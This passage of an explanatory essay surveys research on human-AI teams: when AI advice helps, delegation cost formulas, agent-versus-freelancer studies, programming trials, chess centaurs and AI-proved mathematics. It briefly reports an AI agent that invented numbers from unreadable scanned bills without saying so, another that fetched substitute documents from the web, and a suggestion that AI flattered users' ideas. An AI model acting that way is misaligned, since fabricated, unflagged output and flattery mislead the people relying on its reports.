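Judging first therefore seems to work mainly by lowering trust in the AI. This helps people who would otherwise accept any advice, but harms people like the ChatBench workers, who gave the AI too little weight even though they had answered first. Judging first also usefully records the person's independent answer, so an organization can measure how often the person and the AI are each right, or combine their answers by a fixed rule.

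### Withholding advice

If advice hurts when the AI is unsure, designers could show it only when the AI is confident. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested a range of such policies. Participants judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true, with a link to a web search and, under some policies, a probability from GPT-4o. The researchers first measured how accurate about 1,500 people were at each level of the AI's probability. They used the results to design five policies and tried them on about 2,000 others:

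| Who decides | What people see | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything | no AI advice | 68.9% |
| People decide everything | the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People decide everything | one of three levels: low, middle or high | 72.5% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest | no AI advice | 74.7% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest | the AI's probability | 74.9% |

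The AI alone would have scored about 73.3%. Its advice helped when people decided every case. Once the AI decided the cases it was confident about, those with a probability below roughly a third or above roughly two-thirds, showing people its probability on the rest made no significant difference. Nearly all the gain over the AI alone came from dividing the cases between the AI and people.

Withholding the AI's output looks more useful in radiology than in fact-checking. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best way to handle one of the findings in their chest X-ray data, and under it radiologists would read most of their cases without the AI's output. The difference is probably due in large part to how much the person's information overlaps with the AI's. The radiologists and the AI looked at the same image, so an uncertain result from the AI could easily mislead them. The fact-checkers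 could search the web, which GPT-4o could not, and their judgments were only weakly correlated with its own (0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones).

Unlike the radiologists, who underrated the AI, the fact-checkers overrated their own judgment. Of the statements they marked as certainly false, 29% were true. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the weight people gave to the AI would have added only 0.1 points. They suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs are open to advice but overestimate themselves. If so, telling amateurs how accurate the AI is will do little unless they also learn how often they themselves are wrong.

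### Practice with feedback

Feedback could teach people both things. In Berger and colleagues' reanalysis, pairs did best when people received both explanations and the right answers. Feedback without explanations made no clear difference, according to idw's press release about the study, *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (2026). The researchers interpret this to mean that people need feedback to learn when an explanation signals a reliable answer.

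The fact-checking experiment is consistent with this. Participants saw the right answer after every statement, 30 times in the first stage, but the AI gave no explanations. They got faster, but practice had little effect on their accuracy, and they remained overconfident. Thirty statements may be too few to learn from, because someone who is wrong on a quarter of them makes only seven or eight mistakes, spread over many subjects and levels of AI confidence.

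People change their behaviour over longer periods. In the hospital system that Goldsmith-Pinkham studied, radiologists at first rejected 30% of the blood clots the AI flagged, and by the second year they rejected 12%. Individuals still varied widely, with some rejecting half of the AI's positive findings and others almost none. The decline could mean radiologists had learned when the AI was right, or only that they had grown used to agreeing with it. To find out, a hospital would need to establish the true diagnosis in cases where the radiologist and the AI disagreed, and count how often the radiologist was right.

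## Splitting one job into human parts and AI parts

With routing, either the human or the AI handles the whole case, and with advice, both work on the same case. But most jobs have many steps, and a person can keep some of them and hand the rest to an AI. A programmer might decide what a feature should do, let an AI write the code, and then test it.

### Fitts's list and the substitution objection

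The psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues proposed the best-known guide to dividing work in a 1951 report on air traffic control. They listed what people did better than the machines of the time, and what machines did better than people:

| People | Machines |
|---|---|
| Noticing faint lights and sounds | Responding quickly and applying force precisely |
| Recognizing patterns | Repetitive, routine work |
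| Improvising | Storing information briefly, then erasing it |
| Remembering a great deal and recalling what is relevant | Calculation and other deductive reasoning |
| Drawing general conclusions from examples | Doing many things at once |
| Judgment | |

A designer who follows Fitts's list breaks a job into functions and gives each one to a person or a machine, whichever does it better. Several entries are out of date, since software now recognizes many patterns better than people do, but a designer could update them.

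Sidney Dekker and David Woods objected to the method itself in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (2002). "MABA-MABA" stands for "men are better at, machines are better at". They argued that a machine cannot take over one part of a job and leave the rest as it was. The belief that it can is known as the substitution myth. The handover changes the parts that remain and creates new ones, such as instructing the machine, watching it, and working out what it has done when something goes wrong.

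*A Better Way to Think About AI* (Autor and Manyika, 2025) uses the crash of Air France Flight 447 as an example. In June 2009, ice blocked the aircraft's airspeed sensors, and the autopilot switched itself off, as designed. The pilots had to fly by hand, with little recent practice and at least nineteen warning and caution messages to interpret. The aircraft was still flyable, but they put it into a stall and it crashed. The autopilot had handled routine flying well, but this left the pilots less prepared for the emergencies they still had to handle.

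A head-up display shows the plane's direction, pitch and speed on a transparent screen in the pilot's line of sight. The pilot keeps flying, and so already has the controls if the display fails. Autor and Manyika report that planes suffer fewer tail strikes and burst tyres when pilots land with these displays than when they use automatic landing, although the displays automate less. Their argument applies where automation is incomplete and a person has to take over when it fails, so it doesn't extend to an automatic gearbox, which needs no help changing gear.

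The work left to people doesn't always get worse. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 software developers across 103 code repositories before and after they began working with AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. The developers put as much effort into coding as before, tested their code slightly more, and wrote 76.8% longer descriptions of their proposed changes. They also reviewed other people's code faster and less thoroughly, but developers in repositories without agents did too, so the agents probably weren't the cause.

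### When delegating saves time

Briefing an AI and checking its work both take time. Suppose that a person delegates a task, checks the result, and does the task themselves if the AI has failed. On average, this saves time if

briefing + checking + (1 − p) × redoing < doing it oneself

where p is the AI's chance of success. Take a task that needs 60 minutes of a person's time, or 5 minutes to brief an AI and 15 to check its work. If the AI succeeds 70% of the time, delegating takes 5 + 15 + 0.3 × 60 = 38 minutes on average. If it succeeds 30% of the time, delegating takes 62 minutes, slightly longer than doing the task alone. When redoing the task takes as long as doing it in the first place, the two options break even at

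p = (briefing + checking) / doing it oneself

which is 20/60, or 33%, in this example. For someone who could do the same task in 25 minutes, the break-even point is 80%. The faster a person is at a task, the more reliable the AI has to be, unless that person is also faster at briefing and checking.

The AI's working time doesn't count if the person can do something else in the meantime. A failed attempt may also contain usable parts, which makes redoing the task quicker.

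So far, the calculation assumes that checking catches every failure. If it misses a share m of them, nobody redoes those tasks, but the errors cause damage later. The average cost of delegating becomes

briefing + checking + (1 − p) × [(1 − m) × redoing + m × damage]

Suppose the AI succeeds 70% of the time and each missed error later takes up 300 minutes of someone's time. A 15-minute check misses 20% of failures, and a 5-minute check misses half of them. For simplicity, the person makes no errors when working alone.

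| | Minutes spent on the task | Tasks with a missed error | Minutes including later damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing it oneself | 60 | 0% | 60 |
| Delegating, 15-minute check | 34 | 6% | 52 |
| Delegating, 5-minute check | 19 | 15% | 64 |

A manager who counted only the time spent on the task would prefer the quick check, although it costs more overall than using no AI. People make mistakes too, so a fair comparison would add the cost of theirs to the first row.

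If checking is fast and strict, delegating to AI can save time even when the AI usually fails. If checking took one minute instead of 15, the success rate needed to break even in the example would fall from 33% to 10%. The mathematician Terence Tao argues that how much automation people can use well depends on how strictly they verify the results, according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao argues AI could bring division of labor to math*. Mathematicians have traditionally had to frame a problem, find a strategy, carry it out, verify the result and write it up themselves. Tao thinks AI and formal verification, in which a computer checks every step of a proof, could let them divide this work. A person would still have to confirm that the computer had checked the theorem they meant.

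In most office work, checking is slower and the AI's chance of success is harder to know. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six AI models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for an employee, not even the two in the title, which ranked highest on Epoch AI's index of capabilities. They might still be worth using. An employee who failed half their tasks would soon lose their job, but an AI with the same record could save time if its failures were easy to spot.

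### How people and agents do the same work

Researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford compared people and AI agents step by step in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025). They chose 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design, such as checking attendance records or designing a logo. They hired three qualified freelancers for each task, 48 in all, and recorded their screens, keystrokes and mouse movements. Four agents did the same tasks.

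The agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than the humans'. On tasks both completed successfully, the agents took 88.3% less time. The freelancers charged an average of $24.79 per task. The researchers could estimate costs for two of the agents, which were $0.94 and $2.39 per task.

Some of the failures were hard to notice. One agent could not read the figures on scanned bills, so it made up plausible numbers and entered them in a spreadsheet without mentioning the problem. Another had trouble reading the company reports it was given and searched the web for other copies. Checking that a spreadsheet exists and looks sensible would not catch invented numbers. Someone would have to compare it with the bills, which could take nearly as long as typing in the numbers.

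The freelancers could also use AI, and about a quarter of them did. Those who gave AI a single step, such as suggesting ideas for a logo, worked 24.3% faster than people who used no AI and followed mostly the same steps. Those who gave AI the whole task worked 17.7% slower, and much of their work shifted from making things to reviewing and debugging its output.

This seems to be weak support for Dekker and Woods, because the percentages imply that only about nine people gave AI a single step and about three gave it the whole task. Wang and colleagues also suggest that less skilled workers may have been more likely to hand over the whole task, which could by itself explain why the people who did so were slower.

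The researchers also deliberately split a data analysis between a person and an AI agent called Manus, which had failed at the task alone because it could not navigate the folders. When a person collected the files first, the agent did the analysis correctly, 68.7% faster than a person working alone. The researchers chose this task because the agent had got stuck on it, so the result shows what a good split can achieve rather than the average gain.

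Wang and colleagues recommend dividing work by how easily a program can do each step. An agent can clean a spreadsheet, a person should read scanned bills, and designing a logo lies somewhere in between. This is an updated Fitts's list, and it will probably go out of date as the original did. The agents in the study ran on models from 2025 or earlier, and many of their failures came from poor vision. Newer models may already have better vision.

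The study also found that a longer briefing was worth the time when the agent lacked a good method, but not when it lacked the ability. Given a step-by-step description of how a person had done the scanned bills, the agent read them one at a time and got them right. A similar description did not get Manus through the folders, probably because it already knew what to do but could not do it.

### Programmers with and without AI

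METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomized trial of AI's effect on programming speed, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen experienced developers listed the tasks they planned to do on software projects they already knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI.

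When the developers used the AI tools of February to June 2025, their tasks took 19% longer (confidence interval 2% to 39%), yet they believed afterwards that AI had made them about 20% faster. One likely reason for the slowdown is that they knew their code well enough to work quickly on their own, while an AI without this knowledge needed careful briefing and checking.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It included ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result is statistically significant, and METR considers the data an unreliable guide to the true effect.

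By then, many developers did not want to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI saves the most time, and the true gain was probably larger than estimated. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

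METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave all participants the same task, so nobody could hold back tasks that suited AI. They had eight hours to speed up a program for training an AI model, with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, randomly assigned. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight. This comparison shows how quickly the benefit of AI help is growing, but not how either group would have done without AI.

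These trials all measure time but not how well the code holds up later. Some developers in the second trial also said the quality of their work, or the number of tests they wrote, depended on whether they could use AI.

### Why open-ended work may divide better

In Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis, human-AI pairs did better on creation tasks than on decision tasks, relative to the better partner alone. One possible reason is that a decision has a single answer. If a doctor and an AI disagree about a diagnosis, one has to give way, and the pair gets the diagnosis wrong whenever that one was right. But a proposal for a new product can combine an idea from the AI, a correction from a chemist and a price from someone who knows the market.

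*The Cybernetic Teammate*, published in Organization Science in 2026, reports a large 2024 experiment on work of this kind, in which 791 employees of the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble spent a day developing ideas for their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool based on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and one from the commercial side. Experts rated every proposal from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used AI.

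| | Average quality, in standard deviations | Proposals in the top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 0 (baseline) | 5.8% |
| Two people | +0.24 | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | +0.37 | 7.7% |
| Two people with AI | +0.39 | 15.0% |

One person with AI did at least as well on average as two people without it. The AI also seems to have supplied some of the knowledge a colleague would have brought. Without AI, researchers working alone tended to propose technical ideas and commercial staff marketing ones, but this difference disappeared when they used AI. Giving a person with AI a human teammate did little to improve average quality. It may have increased the number of outstanding proposals, although that difference fell just short of statistical significance.

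The experiment also shows which steps the AI improved. Participants wrote down five ideas, picked one, and developed it into a full proposal. Those with AI had better ideas on average but were worse at picking the best of their five. They picked the best one about 37% of the time, compared with about 50% for pairs without AI and 20% for a random choice.

If the quality of ideas follows a bell curve, the best of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations better than a typical idea. Someone who picks the best one half the time, and otherwise picks at random from the other four, ends up with an idea 0.44 standard deviations above average. Someone who picks the best one only 37% of the time ends up 0.25 above. So AI has to raise the average idea by about 0.19 standard deviations to make up for the poorer choice. AI did more than that in the experiment, since people with AI still chose better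 ideas than people without it. But they might have done even better by using AI to produce ideas and then choosing as carefully as the pairs without AI.

The paper suggests several reasons for the poorer choices. The AI may have praised whatever people showed it, whereas a colleague might have objected, and people may understand an idea less well if they did not work it out themselves. The researchers did not test these explanations. They also did not assign AI to some steps and not others, so the best way to split the work is still unknown.

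The experiment shows augmentation but cannot show complementarity, because nobody tested the AI alone. In many proposals, the AI had written more than three-quarters of the sentences, so it is unclear how much the person added. Proposals written with AI were also more than twice as long. But among those written without AI, longer proposals did not get better ratings, so length probably doesn't explain the gain.

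Scientists already divide the work of finding ideas in a similar way. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analyzes over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. When looking for a new direction, the scientists often asked the AI to propose one, but on a specific research question they usually supplied the idea and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it. They followed up on the AI's output after about a third of their requests, and more often when the request needed greater expertise. These figures exclude any checking they did outside the chat.

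But open-ended work, such as a proposal, has no answer key, so a person may not notice that the AI's contribution is weak. This raises the share of missed errors in the delegation formula.

### The bottleneck moves

When AI speeds up one part of a job, the other parts limit the overall gain. If AI makes a share s of the work k times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − s + s/k)

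In computer engineering, Amdahl's law describes how the part of a job that isn't sped up limits how much faster the whole job can get. Suppose a research project spends 40% of its time on reading, planning and analysis, and 60% on experiments. If AI makes the first part four times faster, the whole project becomes 1.43 times faster. Even if the first part took no time, the project would be only 1.67 times faster.

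In an organization that runs many projects, unfinished work can also pile up. A laboratory that comes up with four hypotheses a month and can test three adds one to its backlog each month. If AI doubles the number of hypotheses to eight, the laboratory still tests three, and its backlog grows by five a month.

Software companies have run into this problem. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) analysed records of engineering work at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026, comparing firms that adopted AI tools at different times. After firms adopted AI agents, their engineers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more batches of code for review. But the firms did not complete significantly more tasks, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. The tasks don't seem to have become larger either. Reviews took longer, and a larger share of the code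 needed revision. Awan did not find that agents slowed reviews down, so the delay may depend on how strictly an organization reviews its code.

Scientists describe a similar shift. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. But 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. According to Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, 89% of those who saved time spent more than a tenth of it checking the AI's output, and 46% spent more than a quarter.

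These figures are the scientists' own estimates, and METR's first trial showed that people can believe AI is speeding them up when it is slowing them down. Hall also notes that the researchers recruited participants through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. The reports of growing backlogs are perhaps more believable than the estimates of hours saved, because a scientist can see a list of untested ideas but has to imagine how long the work would have taken without AI.

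How far the bottleneck moves depends on how results are checked. In mathematics and computer science, a researcher can check a result by reading a proof or running code. In biology, checking a prediction about a protein may mean making the protein and testing it. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, Codreanu tells Gamble (2026) that some computational fields can complete the whole cycle on a computer, while others still depend on physical experiments. In fields that depend on experiments, faster thinking mostly means more ideas waiting to be tested in the laboratory.

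The extra hypotheses can still be useful if the laboratory chooses well among them. Suppose the AI's ideas are as good as the scientists' own, quality again follows a bell curve, and the scientists can rank ideas perfectly. The laboratory still runs three experiments, but the ideas it tests are on average 0.92 standard deviations better than a typical idea if it picks the best three of eight, compared with 0.34 if it picks the best three of four.

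Real scientists cannot rank ideas perfectly, and the Procter & Gamble experiment suggests that working with AI may make people worse at ranking them. Codreanu expects AI to help by scoring hypotheses on feasibility, novelty and expected value, but someone would still have to decide how much each criterion matters. An easy experiment with a predictable result scores well on feasibility, and about half of the scientists in the survey said AI already encouraged them towards safer projects.

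## What happens to the human contribution as AI improves

A human-AI pair that beats either partner alone this year may not next year, if the AI improves and the person has nothing left to add. Chess has the longest record of this change because people have played alongside strong programs since the late 1990s.

### Chess with computers

Garry Kasparov, then the world's leading chess player, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. A year later he tried playing with a computer, as he recounts in a 2010 essay in The New York Review of Books. He and Veselin Topalov played a match of "advanced chess" in León, Spain, in which each could consult a program during the game. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, but with computers they drew 3–3. Both players could use the programs to catch tactical mistakes, so Kasparov's superior calculation no longer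 gave him an advantage.

In 2005 the Playchess website held a "freestyle" tournament, open to any team of people and computers. Two amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with three ordinary computers. According to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), they were rated 1685 and 1398, and some of the grandmasters they faced were rated about 1,000 points higher. Without computers, a player rated that far below an opponent would expect to score about one point in 300 games.

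The winners described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They usually picked up to three promising moves, analysed each separately, and compared the results across different chess programs (engines). They had studied how each engine evaluated certain kinds of position, and they looked for consequences too far ahead for the engines to calculate. In the decisive game they rejected a pawn move that almost every engine ranked first and chose a queen move that made their opponent's plan harder to carry out.

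Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good process could beat a strong player with a machine and a worse process. The final alone is weak evidence for this, since the amateurs won one game and drew three, but they had also beaten strong teams to reach it.

The machines soon caught up. The chess computer Hydra did badly in 2005, but ChessBase's *Zor-Champ wins Freestyle Tournament* (2006) reports that a team relying on it won the next tournament. In 2007 a computer playing on its own finished first among 112 entrants in the main stage of the sixth tournament, according to ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007). But it came only sixth in the final. *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) reports that a married couple, Vasik and Iweta Rajlich, won the tournament. Vasik had written a chess engine, and Iweta was an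 international master.

Correspondence chess, where players have days to think and may use any engine, is the best place to look for a human contribution today. Edwards won the 32nd world championship with only two more wins than losses, and one of his wins came from an opponent's clerical error (Edwards, 2023, *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*). The winner of the fifth championship, held before players had useful engines, had twelve more wins than losses. By August 2026, players had finished 54% of the games in the 34th final, and all of those games were draws (Tani, 2026, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*).

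Edwards thinks people's main remaining hope is slow manoeuvring over dozens of moves, which engines may not calculate far enough ahead to evaluate. He tried this in the 32nd final, where he needed his opponent to keep advancing a pawn. Provoking one advance took 37 moves. The next would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which entitles either player to claim a draw, so he gave up the plan and the game ended in a draw.

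These draws don't prove that the human adds nothing, because both sides have a person and an engine, and equally good human contributions would cancel out. But if perfect play leads to a draw, as most experts believe, a player whose engine almost never makes a mistake has very little left to improve.

### A better AI can make the team worse

The 2005 winners knew their engines' weaknesses, but a new version of an engine could have made that knowledge useless. Anyone who has learned when to trust an AI system faces the same problem.

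Suppose that an AI is right on 80% of cases and always wrong on the other 20%, which are all of one recognizable type. Its user has learned to ignore it on that type and gets 90% of those cases right alone, so the team scores 98%. The developer then releases an update that is right on 90% of cases. The new version handles the old problem cases perfectly but fails on a different type, which makes up 10% of cases. The user keeps overruling the AI where it is now right and following it where it is now wrong:

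| | AI alone | Team just after the update | Team once the user has adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 80% | – | 98% |
| Update that makes new mistakes | 90% | 88% | 99% |
| Update that only removes half of the old mistakes | 90% | 98% | 99% |

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal et al., 2019) reports experiments that showed this effect. People did a repetitive task with AI advice and learned where the AI went wrong, for example on blue squares. Some then received a compatible update, which might fail only on small blue squares, while others received one that introduced new errors. Compatible updates improved the team's performance, but incompatible ones lowered it even though the AI had become more accurate. Performance stabilized again once people had learned the new pattern.

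Developers can reduce the problem by penalizing new mistakes when they retrain a model, though this makes the model somewhat less accurate overall. In *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020) fitted the penalty to each user's experience, which improved the trade-off by about 20% on average and by much more for some users. But the loss will last if new versions arrive faster than people can learn their weaknesses.

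### When a computer can check the answer

A person who doesn't know when to trust an AI can still use it safely if a computer can check every answer. In the delegation formula, checking then takes almost no effort and misses almost no errors. The AI can also make repeated attempts: if each independent attempt has a 5% chance of success, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one of 100 will pass the check. With such a check, no person needs to inspect or correct the AI's work, and the human share of the job could fall to zero.

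People may also lose the job of choosing between a person's answer and a machine's. Shoresh (2024), in *Modeling the Centaur*, combined a program that imitates human chess players with a much stronger engine. The simulated team had high potential to beat both, provided there was a way to tell which program's move to use. A neural network without any chess expertise learned to make this choice better than an expert.

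Mathematics and theoretical computer science are the clearest test, because software such as Lean can formally verify proofs. In October 2025, the mathematician Ernest Ryu used ChatGPT on a question about an optimization method that had been open for 42 years. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes how ChatGPT kept producing wrong proofs that contained useful steps. Ryu checked each attempt and fed the correct parts back to ChatGPT. He proved a simplified version in about 12 hours of work, and the full result a few days later. This looks like complementarity, since Ryu had failed to solve the problem before and ChatGPT's proofs were wrong.

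A year later, AI needed much less help. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture in number theory. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson notes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof came with 17.4 million lines of Lean code. Reading it at one line a second, without a break, would take about 200 days.

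Three days after Aaronson's post, Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a 1979 conjecture about which calculations have no efficient method. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that the proofs came out within hours of each other, both with Lean checks. People chose the problem, but choosing it took little insight because it was already one of the best-known in its field.

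Amateurs can now contribute to mathematics much as Cramton and Stephen did to chess. Nature (2026) reports that Liam Price, who has no formal training in mathematics, used ChatGPT to solve an open problem collected by the mathematician Paul Erdős. This is weaker evidence of a human contribution than the 2005 chess tournament, because ChatGPT produced the strategy that surprised specialists, whereas Cramton and Stephen compared their engines and sometimes overruled them.

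### The spanning-tree paper

On the same day as the VP ≠ VNP proofs, Khanna, Putterman and Song (2026) solved another old problem in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network, such as towns that need a power line. Computer scientists wanted a method that makes no random choices and whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. They already had a method that fast that used random choices, and one without random choices that came extremely close. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, writes that his wife, also a computer scientist, had spent about two years on the problem.

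The three researchers, whom Aaronson quotes, say that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra produced all the main ideas in the proof, with "minimal human intellectual intervention". They say their own part was to carefully verify the proof, then simplify and clarify it. This differs from the usual picture of a human-AI team, in which the person has the ideas and the machine does the routine work.

Verification may not remain a human job for long. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), a paper from the same month that cites the spanning-tree result, has Lean files for its main results. Its acknowledgements also credit GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra with help on drafting, exposition and some of the proofs, so people and AI already share the work of explaining results.

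However, much of the AI's output still lacks a formal check. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 188 papers in computer science, combinatorics and related fields that an unreleased OpenAI model had produced by early October. Only some have Lean proofs, and OpenAI warns that some of the others could have problems. Until someone formalizes those papers, experts have to read them, which takes much longer than the model needs to write them.

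### What people may still have to offer

People often have information that the AI lacks, and this can stay useful even when the AI is far more accurate. The model of overlap and trust from the discussion of AI advice shows how useful. Take a person who is right 76.0% of the time alone, shares no evidence with the AI, and weighs its advice ideally:

| AI alone | Person with AI | Share of the AI's errors removed |
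|---|---|---|
| 76.0% | 84.1% | 34% |
| 92.1% | 94.3% | 28% |
| 98.3% | 98.7% | 25% |

As the AI improves, the accuracy gained by adding a person shrinks from eight percentage points to less than half a point. But the person still removes a quarter of the remaining errors, and in this model that share never falls below about 22%, however good the AI becomes. Removing those errors could be well worthwhile if each one would kill someone.

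The gain in the last row is so small that one additional mistake in every 230 or so cases would erase it. This is why Amin and colleagues conclude that AI alone will eventually outperform the pair if AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it. People may also lose the advantage of knowing things the AI doesn't. For example, a doctor knows what a patient said, but a hospital could give the AI a recording of the conversation.

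Goals are harder to hand over to an AI. An AI can calculate which treatment gives a patient the longest life, but the patient may prefer a shorter life with less pain. Akshay Venkatesh, a Fields Medal winner, told Quanta Magazine that there are endless ways to formulate any piece of mathematics, and that human values govern the choice. Most experiments on human-AI teams give both partners a fixed question, so they don't measure what the human contributes by choosing the goal. The human could make that contribution without improving the team's score.

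But deciding what to work on may take one person a few minutes, while the work itself used to employ a whole department. The need for someone to decide is a much stronger reason to keep people in charge than to expect that many of them will have work to do.

### Comparative advantage

Even a person who is worse than the AI at everything can be worth including if there isn't enough AI to do all the work. Economists call this comparative advantage. Suppose a laboratory has one AI system and one researcher, each available for eight hours a day, and every analysis needs a short report.

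| Output per hour | AI | Researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Analyses | 12 | 1 |
| Reports | 6 | 3 |

The AI is twelve times as fast at analyses and twice as fast at reports. Each report it writes takes time in which it could have done two analyses. Each report the researcher writes uses up only a third of an analysis, so the researcher should write reports:

| Arrangement | Analyses completed with a report, per day |
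|---|---|
| AI alone | 32 |
| AI, with the researcher doing analyses | about 35 |
| AI, with the researcher writing reports | 48 |
| Two AI systems, no researcher | 64 |

The researcher raises output by half, despite being worse at both tasks. But the argument fails if AI capacity is cheap. The researcher's day adds 16 finished analyses, which the AI could produce in four more hours. At $5 an hour, those hours would cost $20, so the laboratory has no reason to pay the researcher more than that for the day. Comparative advantage can guarantee that a person has something useful to do, but not that the work pays a living wage.

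It also fails if involving the person takes more of the AI's time than it saves. If the AI can write a report in ten minutes but spends longer than that briefing the researcher and correcting each report, the laboratory gets more done without the researcher.

AI already looks cheap for many ordinary tasks. In Wang and colleagues' comparison of freelancers and AI agents, two of the agents cost less than a tenth as much per task as the freelancers. The agents failed more often, so they were not necessarily better value, but at those prices there is little reason to hire a person who is worse at everything. The strongest systems can still be scarce. Most mathematicians cannot use the unreleased model behind OpenAI's papers, so they have to work alone or with weaker AI.

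### Two forecasts for mathematics

Terence Tao, who thinks AI could bring division of labour to mathematics, expects people to remain part of the team. In April 2026 he told Quanta Magazine that people and AI could work together like workers digging a tunnel with a shovel and a pickaxe. He also compared the AI of the time to small jumping robots that could sometimes leap up a wall a person couldn't climb, but couldn't plan a route up a mountain. He said it was nowhere near solving the hardest problems in mathematics.

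Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July 2026, expects a much shorter partnership. In his prize lecture, he predicted that AI would become superhuman at mathematics within a few years, including at proposing conjectures and finding insightful definitions as well as proving theorems (Freiberger and Thomas, *ICM 2026*, 2026). He was about to take leave from mathematics to work for Google DeepMind. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, gave a longer estimate in April, telling Quanta Magazine that he would be shocked if AI were not producing mathematics better than every human's, by many measures, within 20 years.

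Events have supported Tsimerman's view on proofs. AI proved the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis only seven months after Tao's remark about Everests. Tao was describing the systems of the time and allowed that they would improve, but few people expected them to improve so much so soon.

His case that human-AI teams will last now depends less on proofs. In a lecture at the same congress as Tsimerman's, he argued that mathematicians should place more value on verifying results, explaining them, and absorbing them into the theory that the next generation learns. He thinks absorbing them is the hardest step for AI to optimize. That depends partly on whether solving problems is the real goal of mathematics.

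Conjectures and definitions are a harder test than proofs, because Lean cannot check whether an idea is interesting. In October 2025, five mathematicians used Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI system that writes and improves programs, to study ways of reordering a set of objects. It produced a program of about 50 lines. One of the mathematicians, Jordan Ellenberg, realized that the program became much shorter when the number of objects was a power of two. The group then found higher-dimensional cubes, a structure that specialists had missed for 50 years and that nobody had asked the AI to find. People recognized that the pattern the AI produced mattered, but if Tsimerman is right, AI will soon do that too.

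## How a combination can reach its stated goal and miss the real one

A mathematician who proves a theorem by hand usually comes to understand why it is true, so a university that wants understanding can ask for proofs. The proof is the *explicit goal*, the result that people state and check. Understanding is an *implicit goal*, a benefit that comes with the work without anyone asking for it. *Decoupling* is the separation of these two goals, which happens when an AI finds the proof and the mathematician doesn't do the work that would have led to understanding.

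Older technology has had similar effects. Gans (2026), in *The Mathematicians are struggling*, gives an example from his student days in the 1980s. Library shelves grouped books by topic, so people who came for one book often found a more useful one beside it. Online search finds the requested book faster, but people no longer come across the others on the way.

### More proofs, less understanding

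Suppose ten hours of work by hand produce one proof and one unit of understanding, while each hour with AI produces one proof but only 0.05 units of understanding. Suppose also that an hour spent studying a finished proof adds 0.12 units.

| How the mathematician spends ten hours | Proofs | Understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Working by hand | 1 | 1 |
| Working with AI | 10 | 0.5 |
| Two hours with AI, eight hours studying the proofs | 2 | 1.06 |

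If ten hours of work with AI gave a mathematician ten times as many proofs but half as much understanding as ten hours without it, a university that counted only proofs would see a clear case of augmentation.

The last row beats work by hand on both counts, so using AI doesn't have to reduce understanding if people spend enough of the saved time studying. But this depends on how much they learn from reading a proof rather than searching for one. If study added only 0.08 units an hour, one hour with AI and nine of study would yield 0.77 units, less than working by hand.

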